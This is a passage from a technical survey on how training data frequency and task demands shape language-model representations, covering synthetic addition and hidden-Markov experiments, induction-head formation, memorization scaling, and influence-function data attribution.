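Each comparison requires training at least one new model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and larger models need more tokens to train well, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much compute. Ten versions of a corpus with three seeds each would take thirty runs.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduced the computation needed by running ten experiments in a single training run. Together the experiments changed only 1.8% of 210 billion training tokens, and the models had up to 2.7 billion parameters. Five of the experiments replicated earlier results. They also developed a test for interference between experiments, based on continuing the training of an existing model, and found very little. Combining experiments works well for adding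 a set of invented facts, but it would be much harder for the number experiments, since each of those affects every number in the corpus.

Fine-tuning a finished model on one odd example and checking what else changes takes even less compute. In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) trained models to remove "-er" from a word like "taller". The change spread mainly to other comparatives, while a change to a word like "teacher" spread mainly to other nouns of that type. In untrained models, changes spread only between words that shared tokens. The method can suggest which examples a model treats alike, and so which sentences to remove in a full experiment, but it cannot show what caused the grouping.

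The effects of removing text seem to grow with scale. Sindlinger and colleagues also removed four grammatical phenomena from corpora of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. With the two largest corpora, accuracy fell to about chance or below for three of the four. With the smallest, accuracy on some phenomena could not fall much, because the models scored below chance even when trained on the full text. They used only one seed per corpus and chose phenomena they expected to depend on specific examples, which may be why they found larger effects than earlier studies. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the damage to medical predictions also increased with size. An unfiltered model could match the largest filtered one on medical text with less than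 a seven-thousandth of the computation. A null result from a small model is therefore weak evidence that a large one would be unaffected.

The finding that number frequency is enough to produce the spikes probably holds for larger models, because they also have to match the overall frequencies of numbers. The exact probe scores are less likely to carry over. Last digits are more separable in GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, than in Fu and colleagues' larger model, so the content and amount of training text must matter as well as model size. A model restricted to one number per segment might score well above 45 if trained on more text.

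The 300-million-parameter transformer also lacks some of the structure found in larger models. For period 3, the probe stayed near chance on this model but scored 34.3 on Llama 3.2 1B, 73.7 on Llama 3.2 3B and 99.8 on Llama 3 8B. Altering the small model's training text therefore cannot reveal what produces this structure. The experiment would need a model large enough, or trained for long enough, to develop it.

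## Training on synthetic data

Generating the training data avoids the side effects of altering real text. A program that writes addition problems can use all numbers equally often or make round ones more common, and its answers are correct either way. The greatest-common-divisor experiment likewise changed how often networks saw large numbers while keeping the task fixed. A program can also keep the same numbers and change the question, for example by asking for the larger number instead of the sum. This shows whether a task demand can create structure that the frequencies don't explain.

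### Sums that wrap around at 1,000

Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on only addition problems. The models had 300 million parameters, as in the experiments on text, and only the answers counted towards the loss. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokenizer split long ones into groups of three digits. In the other, the two numbers and their sum were all below 1,000, so each was a single token. They ran each version with two optimizers and two seeds.

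With long numbers, both optimizers produced sharp spikes, and linear probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect. With single-token sums, the probes stayed near chance for every period, and the spikes varied with the optimizer and the seed. One AdamW run memorized for a long time before suddenly learning to add new pairs, while the other did not learn all its training examples. A probe that placed the embeddings on a circle got the last digit right for 84% of held-out numbers after training on long sums, and for 11% after training on single-token sums.

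To see why the length of the numbers matters, consider how a model writes the answer to 215,640,872 + 104,733,459 in groups of three digits:

- 872 + 459 = 1,331, so the last token is 331 and 1 carries over.
- 640 + 733 + 1 = 1,374, so the middle token is 374 and 1 carries over.
- 215 + 104 + 1 = 320, so the first token is 320.

In general, each token of the answer is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

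where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the matching tokens of the two numbers and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, which is 0 or 1.

Dropping the thousand from 872 + 459 = 1,331 does not change the last digit. The digits 2 and 9 add up to 11, and 331 ends in 1. But dropping the thousand does change the remainder after division by 7, because 1,000 is not a multiple of 7. Both 872 and 459 leave a remainder of 4, so their sum should leave 1, but 331 leaves 2. If a period divides 1,000, the model can therefore always find the remainder of the last token by adding the remainders of the two numbers. With a period of 10, it has to learn only 100 combinations of last digits instead of a million combinations of tokens. This narrows the last token from 1,000 possibilities to 100, which reduces the uncertainty by about 2.3 nats.

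When the whole sum is below 1,000, nothing wraps around, so remainders after division by 7 add up as reliably as last digits do. The numbers' sizes also add up reliably, and a model could represent them along a line. Fu and colleagues point out that the training examples would look the same if the task were addition modulo 1,111. Since the task favours no particular period, it makes sense that the result depends on the optimizer and the seed. Only about 500,000 such sums exist, and each appeared roughly a thousand times in training, so the models could also have memorized them.

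In a slightly different derivation, Fu and colleagues argue that the output layer raises the Fourier power for period 1,000, and with it the power for every period that divides 1,000. But for the numbers from 0 to 999, the power for period 1,000 includes every wave except the constant one, so it is high whenever the embeddings are far apart, whatever their pattern. The smaller sums are a better reason to expect period 10 in particular, but they show only that the task rewards this structure. A model could in principle do without it by adding the sizes and subtracting 1,000 when necessary.

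### Other bases and tokenizers

If the demands of addition select the periods, a different number system should select different ones. Fu and colleagues tested this with six-digit sums in three bases:

| Base | Periods with separable remainders |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5, 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5, 15 |
| 16 | none |

The result for base 15 is strong evidence that a task demand can make numbers separable, because people don't habitually round to multiples of 15 and the generated numbers have no surrounding words that could group them.

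The result for base 16 is harder to explain. Fu and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the Chinese remainder theorem. In base 10, the remainders after division by 2 and 5 together determine the last digit, so a model can solve two smaller, independent problems and combine the answers. It can do the same with 3 and 5 in base 15, but 16 is a power of 2 and can't be split this way. This can't be the full explanation, because in any base, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether each of its two parts is odd or even. A model that represented this in base 16 could rule out half of the possible answers, yet the probe for period 2 stayed at chance. It would help to compare how accurately the three models add, since a model that never learned base-16 addition might lack the structure for that reason alone.

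The researchers also trained on six-digit decimal sums with two tokenizers. With three-digit tokens, the model developed the usual spikes and separable digits. With tokens of up to six digits, which made most numbers single tokens, it developed neither. The sums were the same, so the tokenizer caused the difference, but wraparound may not be the reason. Six-digit tokens also require up to a million number embeddings instead of a thousand, so each one gets far fewer updates. The comparison of nine-digit and three-digit sums avoids this problem because both versions use the same number tokens, but it changes the sums. Both results fit the wraparound explanation, and neither experiment has the other's main flaw.

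### Circles and maps from uncorrelated inputs

Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small transformer trained on modular addition places numbers on circles and uses rotations to add them. Prieto and colleagues repeated a simplified version of the experiment to test whether such circles need correlated inputs. Their network received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to output their sum modulo 113. In a second task, it received two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and had to output which of eight compass directions led from the second city to the first. Each pair occurred only once across the training and validation data, so no two numbers or cities appeared together more often than any other two.

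The numbers still formed circles and the cities a map. A linear probe trained on the coordinates of some cities located held-out ones with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Prieto and colleagues then checked whether the networks used these value-coding directions, which represent the sines and cosines or the coordinates. They replaced either those directions or all the others with their average values:

| Accuracy (%) | Modular addition | City directions |
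|---|---|---|
| Network unchanged | 100.00 | 97.94 |
| Only value-coding directions kept | 93.99 | 93.16 |
| Value-coding directions removed | 3.11 | 22.43 |
| Guessing | 0.9 | 12.5 |

The directions that the networks could do without made up over 90% of the embedding space. (The guessing rate for the cities assumes that all eight answers are equally common.)

Even when inputs are uncorrelated, counts may still explain a model's representation, because the answers are also part of the data. Modular addition rules out an explanation from counts of pairs. If one number is 40 and the other can be anything, every answer from 0 to 112 is equally likely, so a table of how often each number occurs with each answer contains no information. The structure is only in the combination of both numbers with the answer. In the map task, however, Seattle lies north-west of most American cities and Miami lies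 south-east of most, so counting how often each city occurs with each answer would give a rough map without any comparison of coordinates. The map still shows that inputs need not occur together for a model to learn a shape, but modular addition is a clearer example of task demand creating one.

### Keeping track of a hidden state

Addition is an unusual task for a language model. Predicting a sequence that depends on something hidden, such as a topic or a speaker's intention, is more typical. The standard simple source of such sequences is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states at random and emits a token at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses these processes to calculate the geometry that good prediction should require, then looks for it in a trained model.

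One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Its hidden state is what comes next: a 0, a 1 or a random bit. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know the state but can assign a probability to each possibility. These three probabilities are the belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row, and the next token is $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

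The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reader starts with all three states equally likely and sees a 1. A due 1 would certainly produce it, and a random bit would do so half the time. The reader should therefore think it twice as likely that the 1 was due. After a due 1 comes a random bit, and after a random bit comes a 0, which gives the second row of this table:

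| Tokens seen | 0 is due | 1 is due | Random bit is due | Chance that next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after it. A model scored only on next tokens still benefits from distinguishing these cases, because it will have to predict the later token too.

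Mess3 is a process with three states and three tokens. Each belief about its state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3 and used linear regression to map its 64-dimensional hidden states to points in the triangle. These points formed the fractal, which emerged gradually during training and also appeared in held-out data. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals by itself.

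The fractal, the best-known result, cannot show that the model represents more than its next prediction. In Mess3, a linear formula converts beliefs into next-token probabilities and back, so the two have the same shape. Better evidence comes from a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. There are 36 possible beliefs about this process, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-token predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$).

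In this second process, no two tokens are correlated. Knowing the first bit doesn't help predict the third unless one also knows the second. A co-occurrence table for these sequences would contain only chance values, so the theory of Karkada and colleagues would predict no geometry. The arrangement has to come from what the model computes over several tokens.

Later work has tested how general this is. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the same geometry in recurrent networks, so it does not depend on attention. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains why nearby beliefs should have similar representations. The probability of any future sequence is a linear function of the belief, so contexts with nearly the same belief call for nearly the same predictions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies the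 approach to agents that interact, again calculating the shape and number of dimensions before checking the network. The theory determines which contexts a perfect predictor must distinguish, but a network could store the same distinctions in a less orderly way. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) also notes that analyzing the ideal predictor does not reveal how a trained model will treat sequences it has never seen.

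Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six ordinary open language models that nobody had trained specifically on data from hidden Markov models. They gave the language models prompts of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen them. Predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From that point, linear probes recovered the belief states with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the relevant part of the language model's hidden state with an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse, while edits that kept the correct belief left them about as good.

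The frequency of F and Q in the training text can't explain a geometry that differs from one prompt to the next. Training must have given the models a general ability to infer hidden states, and the prompt determined the geometry. But Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models predicted well, so the results don't show how often this ability works. Probes trained on one process also worked on related processes better than the theory predicts, so some of what they decoded was not specific to the process in the prompt.

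### When repeated pairs produce induction heads

Synthetic data can also show the opposite case, in which the same architecture and the same kind of task give different results because the frequencies differ. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) is an early example. Transformers learned to use examples in the prompt when the training data had many rare classes and when items came in bursts, the way a word might appear ten times in one article and never in the next. Otherwise they tended to memorize the classes in their weights. With Zipfian data, one model could do both. Architecture also mattered, since recurrent networks did not learn from the prompt under any of these conditions.

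Induction heads allow a more exact test because they simply copy what followed a token earlier in the text. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) asked how much repetition it takes for these heads to form. They distinguished frequency, which is how often a token comes up again after an earlier occurrence, and reliability, which is how often the same token follows it as before. They generated text from a table of which tokens follow which on real web pages, set both quantities to chosen values, and trained 60 small two-layer models on it.

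Induction heads formed above a fairly sharp boundary, which the researchers fitted with

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

Copying has to be right about 37% of the time if it is possible at 10% of tokens, and about 89% of the time if it is possible at only 1%.

Reliability mattered more than frequency. Data with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 has as many completed repetitions as data with the two values exchanged, but heads formed only in the first case. The loss suggests why. Say that without copying, a model gives the right continuation a probability of $q$, and that with copying it gives it the reliability $r$. The average saving each time is

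$$r \ln\frac{r}{q} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}.$$

With $q = 0.01$, copying reduces the loss by 3.8 nats when its reliability is 0.9 and by 0.14 nats when its reliability is 0.1. Multiplying by the frequencies of 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.38 and 0.13 nats per token. The same number of repetitions reduces the loss about three times as much when concentrated where copying is reliable, so counting repeated pairs is not enough to predict the benefit of copying. Frequency determines whether the head forms by changing how much copying reduces the loss.

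In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues built the table of successive tokens from scratch. They made overall token frequencies uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian, and varied whether tokens fell into categories with similar successors. At high frequency and reliability, neither property mattered, and heads formed as long as each token depended on the one before it. At low values, no heads formed in any version. The Zipfian shape mattered only near the boundary, where, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only in data that was Zipfian and also had categories. This single setting is weak evidence that Zipf's law plays an important role. It is also less certain than it looks that tokens must depend on their predecessors, because some other measures of copying showed partial success without that dependence.

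Real text gave consistent results. Choosing passages with more repeated pairs produced stronger induction heads but did not make them appear earlier. Their timing depended mostly on the training setup. The number of tokens before they appeared was approximately

$$e^{13.26} \times B^{0.63} \times C^{0.38},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences per update and $C$ is their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this comes to about 46 million tokens. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, and the size of the model made no significant difference. When a structure appears can thus depend on something that is neither a frequency nor a task demand. With sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads did not form at all, probably because so few pairs recur within such short passages.

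### Why rare tokens help

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, give a mathematical account of why rare tokens and bursts encourage induction heads. They consider a simplified transformer that can predict the next token in two ways. It can memorize which token usually follows which, or it can copy from the prompt. Memorizing is quicker to learn, and once the model has done so, copying reduces the loss only where memory fails. Let $f_r$ be the share of cases with rare tokens, which the model cannot memorize, and $f_v$ the share of the remaining cases in which a common token has an unusual successor. Musat and colleagues prove that the training signal for the copying circuit shrinks to approximately

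$$f_r + (1 - f_r) f_v$$

of its original size. If 10% of cases involve rare tokens and 5% of the others have unusual successors, the signal falls to 14.5%. In a long prompt, repeating the relevant pair $b$ times multiplies the signal by about $b$.

This result connects the frequency and task-demand explanations, because token frequencies determine how much of the task the model can do from memory, and the rest of the task creates the demand for copying. A long tail of rare words, as in Zipf's law, keeps that remainder large. The proof depends on strong assumptions. For example, rare tokens get new random embeddings in every sequence, so the model can never learn them, whereas a real model sees even uncommon words many times.

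There is weaker evidence that a Zipfian shape helps models trained on real data. *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law* (He, Zeng and Jiang, 2025) varied the vocabulary size of BERT models. As the vocabulary grew from 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, the fit of the token frequencies to Zipf's law rose from 0.69 to 0.94, and the average score on language tasks rose from 70.1 to 81.4. At 40,000 tokens, the fit was slightly better, but the score fell to 81.0. A larger vocabulary also splits words into fewer pieces and makes texts shorter in tokens, which could explain the improvement. With synthetic data, researchers can vary how Zipfian the frequencies are while keeping vocabulary size, word splitting and text length fixed.

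### Memorizing random sequences

Frequency has the clearest effect when there is nothing to compute. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. The sequences had no pattern, so the models could predict them only by memorizing them, and all were equally hard to memorize. They differed only in frequency; the $k$-th sequence appeared with frequency proportional to $1/k$. The models memorized them roughly in order of frequency until they ran out of capacity, at about half a bit to one bit per parameter.

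Even here, the number of times a model had seen a sequence did not settle whether it had memorized it. Rarer sequences needed fewer presentations. In the 12-layer models, the number of presentations needed was proportional to $k^{-0.7}$, so a sequence 100 times rarer needed only about a twenty-fifth as many. The time until the model had memorized it is the number of presentations divided by the frequency, which gives

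$$\frac{k^{-0.7}}{k^{-1}} = k^{0.3}.$$

A sequence 100 times rarer therefore took only about four times as long.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to practice, since the models reach rare sequences later in training, when memorizing others has made them better at memorizing. To test this, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new random ones partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen, and the largest one-layer model memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation. The attention heads had apparently learned a general way to identify a sequence, while the MLP stored the particular bits. When the researchers put the old MLP back into the model with its newer attention heads, the model again recalled some of the original sequences.

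A fixed number of exposures may therefore be a poor guide to what a model has memorized. The same 100 occurrences can have more effect late in training than early. The exact exponents probably do not carry over to language, because the study defined memorization as 90% accuracy and used data without the grammar or meaning that helps a model memorize real sentences.

### From synthetic data to ordinary text

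An experiment on generated data can show that a cause is sufficient to produce a structure, but the same structure may have a different cause in a model trained on text. For example, training on long sums makes the last digits of numbers separable without any surrounding text. But the model that saw only two tokens of text at a time, and so could not learn to add, still reached about half of the full score. The separable digits in GPT-2 could have come from either route or both. Carrying at 1,000 also cannot explain why a probe can read remainders after division by 7 and 9 from DeepSeek-V3, because neither number divides 1,000.

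The amount of demand differs as well. In Fu and colleagues' synthetic data, every example is a sum. If one token in 10,000 of ordinary text were the answer to a long sum, knowing its last digit would save

$$0.0001 \times 2.3 = 0.00023 \text{ nats per token},$$

and many other features would compete for the same embeddings. A demand that easily shapes a network trained on one task may have little effect in a model that has to learn everything else.

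Negative results may also not hold for other models. Training on single-token sums did not make digits separable in a model that had no other training data and could memorize every example. The same sums might make digits more separable in a model whose digits were already partly separable after training on ordinary text, because the last-digit shortcut would then be easier to learn than the alternatives.

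Researchers could close part of this gap by mixing generated examples into ordinary text, as Chan and colleagues did with comparisons of countries. To study numbers, researchers could remove as many real sums as possible, then add generated ones at several rates. A control would use random numbers in place of the answers. If the digits became more separable only when sums were far more common than in real text, addition would be an unlikely source of the structure in a model such as GPT-2.

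## Tracing a mechanism to training examples

Another method, data attribution, starts from a model trained on ordinary text and estimates how much each training example contributed to something the model does. If a structure comes from frequency, the examples that influence it most should be concentrated in documents that contain the relevant tokens. If it comes from a task demand, influence should be spread over documents that pose the same problem, even if they share few words.

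### The effect of a single example

The obvious way to measure a training example's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the two models, but this takes a training run per example. Influence functions instead use the finished model to estimate what retraining would show. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

The calculation asks how the trained weights $\theta$ would change if one example $z$ counted slightly more. Training normally minimizes the average loss $R(\theta)$. With a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ on $z$, it would minimize

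$$R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta),$$

where $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on $z$. At a minimum, the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss for every weight, is zero. The extra term adds a slope of $\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta)$, so the weights shift by some amount $\Delta\theta$ until the slope of $R$ cancels it. For a small shift, the slope of $R$ changes by $H\Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Setting the total slope to zero gives

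$$\Delta\theta = -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

To find the effect on some quantity $f$, such as the loss on a test sentence, divide by $\varepsilon$ and multiply by the gradient of $f$:

$$I(z,f) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

$-\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is the push that $z$ gives the weights during training, and $H^{-1}$ converts this push into a movement. The push moves the weights far in directions where the loss is nearly flat but very little where it curves sharply, because moving them there would raise the loss on the other examples. $\nabla f$ measures how much this movement changes $f$.

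For a model with a single weight $\theta$, fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, the best value of $\theta$ is the mean, 3. For the example 6, the gradient is $3 - 6 = -3$ and the Hessian is 1, so its influence on $\theta$ is 3. Removing one of three examples corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/3$, so the formula predicts that $\theta$ will fall by 1, to 2. The true value is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The prediction is off because the formula is accurate only for small changes in an example's weight, and this change removes a third of the data. With 1,000 numbers, the predicted change would be within about 0.1% of the true one.

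### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 14 million parameters, that makes about 200 trillion entries, so the matrix is far too large to invert. The exact inverse may not exist either. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that neural networks have directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, and inverting the Hessian would require dividing by it. Researchers therefore add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction.

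A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, EK-FAC assumes that the inputs are independent of the gradients at the output. The layer's Hessian then splits into two much smaller matrices, one for how the inputs vary together and one for how the gradients do. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix with a million rows by two with a thousand rows each. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature along the directions given by the eigenvectors of these two matrices. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) introduced this approach for language models with 810 million parameters or more.

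Researchers disagree about how well the approximations work. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports consistently poor results on three tasks. It points out that if the Hessian has few directions with substantial curvature, damping dominates and the inverse does little more than rescale the gradients. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results on a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, where removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy more than removing the same number chosen at random or by gradient similarity. A high influence score is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to check by retraining.

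### Scoring one attention head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) changed the attribution formula in two ways to identify which training examples caused an induction head to form, whereas most attribution studies identify which examples affected a model's output.

They first replaced the test loss with a score for the head. They generated blocks of random tokens, repeated each block, and measured how much the head's output directly raised the score of the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current one. Because the tokens are random, the head can't score well by having memorized common pairs. They then restricted the gradients and the Hessian to the head's own weights, $\theta_h$:

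$$I_h(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} f_{\text{head}}^\top\, \hat H_{\theta_h}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} L(z,\theta).$$

These weights form four matrices. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes. A positive score means that giving the sample more weight should strengthen the head's copying.

Chen and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, during the window when each model's strongest induction head formed. For the smallest model, the window was steps 1,000 to 1,999, and they scored all 1,024,000 text samples from it. They then repeated the training in two ways. In one, they cancelled the weight updates from the highest-scoring samples, up to about a tenth of the total. In the other, they inserted extra copies of these samples shortly before or during the window.

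Cancelling the updates delayed or weakened the head, and adding copies made it form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen samples had almost no effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one and supply information that induction heads need.

The most influential samples were highly repetitive. One was an XML file of colour settings for a computer terminal, with long, nearly identical blocks of encoded data. Others were LaTeX documents, program code, database rows and meaningless strings such as "Aczg" repeated many times. Samples chosen for one induction head had about ten times as much influence on other induction heads as on heads of other kinds.

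Chen and colleagues tested whether a simple count of repeated tokens could have found the same samples. They built a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for entropy and subject area. The samples chosen by influence still had a larger effect. This agrees with Aoyama and colleagues' earlier finding that the number of repetitions does not determine the benefit of copying, although the control does not show what else about the samples mattered.

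Repetitive text can strengthen induction even when a program generates it. Chen and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V3 extract about 900 patterns from the 2,000 most influential samples and write programs to generate new examples. Adding 100,000 of these examples to the 14-million-parameter model's training raised its induction score from 0.432 to 0.485 by the end of the window. The score is the average share of attention that the head gives to the correct earlier position in a repeated sequence. The largest model's score rose from 0.508 to 0.558 with patterns from the smallest model's influential samples, but only to 0.521 with patterns from its own.

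In a separate comparison on the smallest model, generated examples worked better than real influential ones at amounts up to 50,000, but real ones worked better at 100,000. Chen and colleagues think the generated examples ran out of variety.

### Training on a twentieth of the samples

Influence in these models is uneven but not confined to a few documents. The top 10% of samples account for up to half of the total positive influence. Even when they account for half, the other 90% together contribute just as much, though each has on average one-ninth the influence of a top sample. The total is again the product of frequency and saving. A page of XML may help copying a great deal, while ordinary prose helps a little at a time in far more places.

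Chen and colleagues also cancelled the updates from a random 95% of the samples in the window, and the induction score still rose appreciably. The influential samples were spread evenly through the window, and swapping in influential samples from earlier or later steps worked too. The head's sudden appearance therefore did not depend on a special batch of documents at one moment in training. The best reading is that particular documents affect how quickly the head forms, but the model learns the mechanism from structure found throughout the corpus.

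The 95% result shows that no particular documents are indispensable, but not that prose alone would be enough, because a random twentieth of the samples still contains a twentieth of the XML and LaTeX. Deleting the top tenth comes closer to testing whether prose is enough, and models trained this way eventually reached scores similar to the others'. But the deletions covered only the window in which the head forms. Finding out whether the head needs repetitive markup and code at all would require removing them from the whole corpus.

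The results favour an explanation based on task demand over one based on particular tokens. Colour settings, mathematical notation and database rows share little vocabulary, but copying helps predict all of them. The frequency of such text in the corpus still affects how quickly the head forms.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues directly compared the two patterns of influence in the 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R model. They ranked 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens of the training data, by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. A factual question might ask for the world's tallest mountain. The mathematical questions required two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

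Ruis and colleagues found the answer in a question's 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, they found the answer there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. A lack of answers in the data doesn't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions they found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

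The most influential documents for mathematical questions instead tended to show how to solve the problem. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included a document that gave the formula for a slope or implemented it in code. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for others with different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation in influence. It was also mostly absent for questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, so similar wording cannot explain the whole effect, though shared formatting explained some of it.

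This is good evidence that a document's influence depends more on the procedure it shows than on its particular numbers. It also complicates the finding of Razeghi and colleagues that GPT-J multiplied common numbers more accurately than rare ones. A model could learn the procedure from documents with many different numbers and still carry it out better on familiar ones.

In the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated at the top of the ranking for mathematics than for facts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if facts depend on a few documents and procedures on many. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, but they also say the difference could be noise. The correlation between questions is therefore a better test of the demand explanation than the concentration of influence.

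Their sample was also a small part of the training data. The models could have relied on rare documents outside it, although this seems unlikely for problems as simple as subtracting small numbers.

### Shared words or shared structure

Newer studies test whether the highest-ranked examples are the relevant ones. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this on the facts that their model lost after they removed sentences linking two entities. Sentences naming both entities, such as Paris and France, should have ranked highest, but they made up only 19% of the top ten examples for the model trained on Wikipedia, while 66% named just one of the two.

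The 19% could still be many times the share expected by chance, because sentences with one name are far more common. The result therefore doesn't show that the count of a single name matters more than co-occurrence. The method also favours short texts, because it adjusts for the size of each example's gradient. About a fifth of the top examples were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Still, some of the sentences with one name probably did contribute, since the researchers had removed those too when the name was rare.

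For grammar, the results varied by construction. With the best method, the target construction appeared in up to 86% of the top ten examples for sentences like "There are few cars", but in only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". Many of the rest had a related construction, as in "The boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to its subject.

Dai and colleagues, who removed influential sentences and retrained, measured how those sentences resembled the grammar they supported. A median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the phenomenon itself. The others shared slightly more words with the test sentences than random sentences did, but met the structural conditions for the phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" supported the choice of "themselves" in much more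 complicated sentences.

Retraining confirmed that vocabulary alone did not explain the sentences' influence. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by an ordinary word-matching method lowered accuracy less than removing those chosen by influence. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on other phenomena by only 0.3.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that word matching beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. In the study by Sindlinger and colleagues, word matching found sentences with reflexives perfectly when given a correct and an incorrect version to compare, because the two differ in a single word. An attribution study that claims to have found shared structure should therefore compare its ranking with one based on shared words.

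### Susceptibilities

Another approach avoids inverting the Hessian. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how one component would respond if the training data shifted slightly towards certain tokens. Their measure, the susceptibility, uses many slightly altered copies of the trained model. The alterations are random, but favour weights that keep the loss low. For a component $C$, such as an attention head, and a token $y$ that follows the context $x$, the susceptibility is

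$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\right).$$

Here $\phi_C$ is the rise in the overall loss when only the weights of $C$ change, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, and $L$ is the overall loss. The covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Suppose changes that make a head worse overall also make "Potter" less likely after a second "Harry". Then the head probably helps to predict "Potter", and its susceptibility for that token is negative after the head's average over all tokens is subtracted. Replacing $\phi_C$ with the loss on a test example turns the measure into a version of the influence function.

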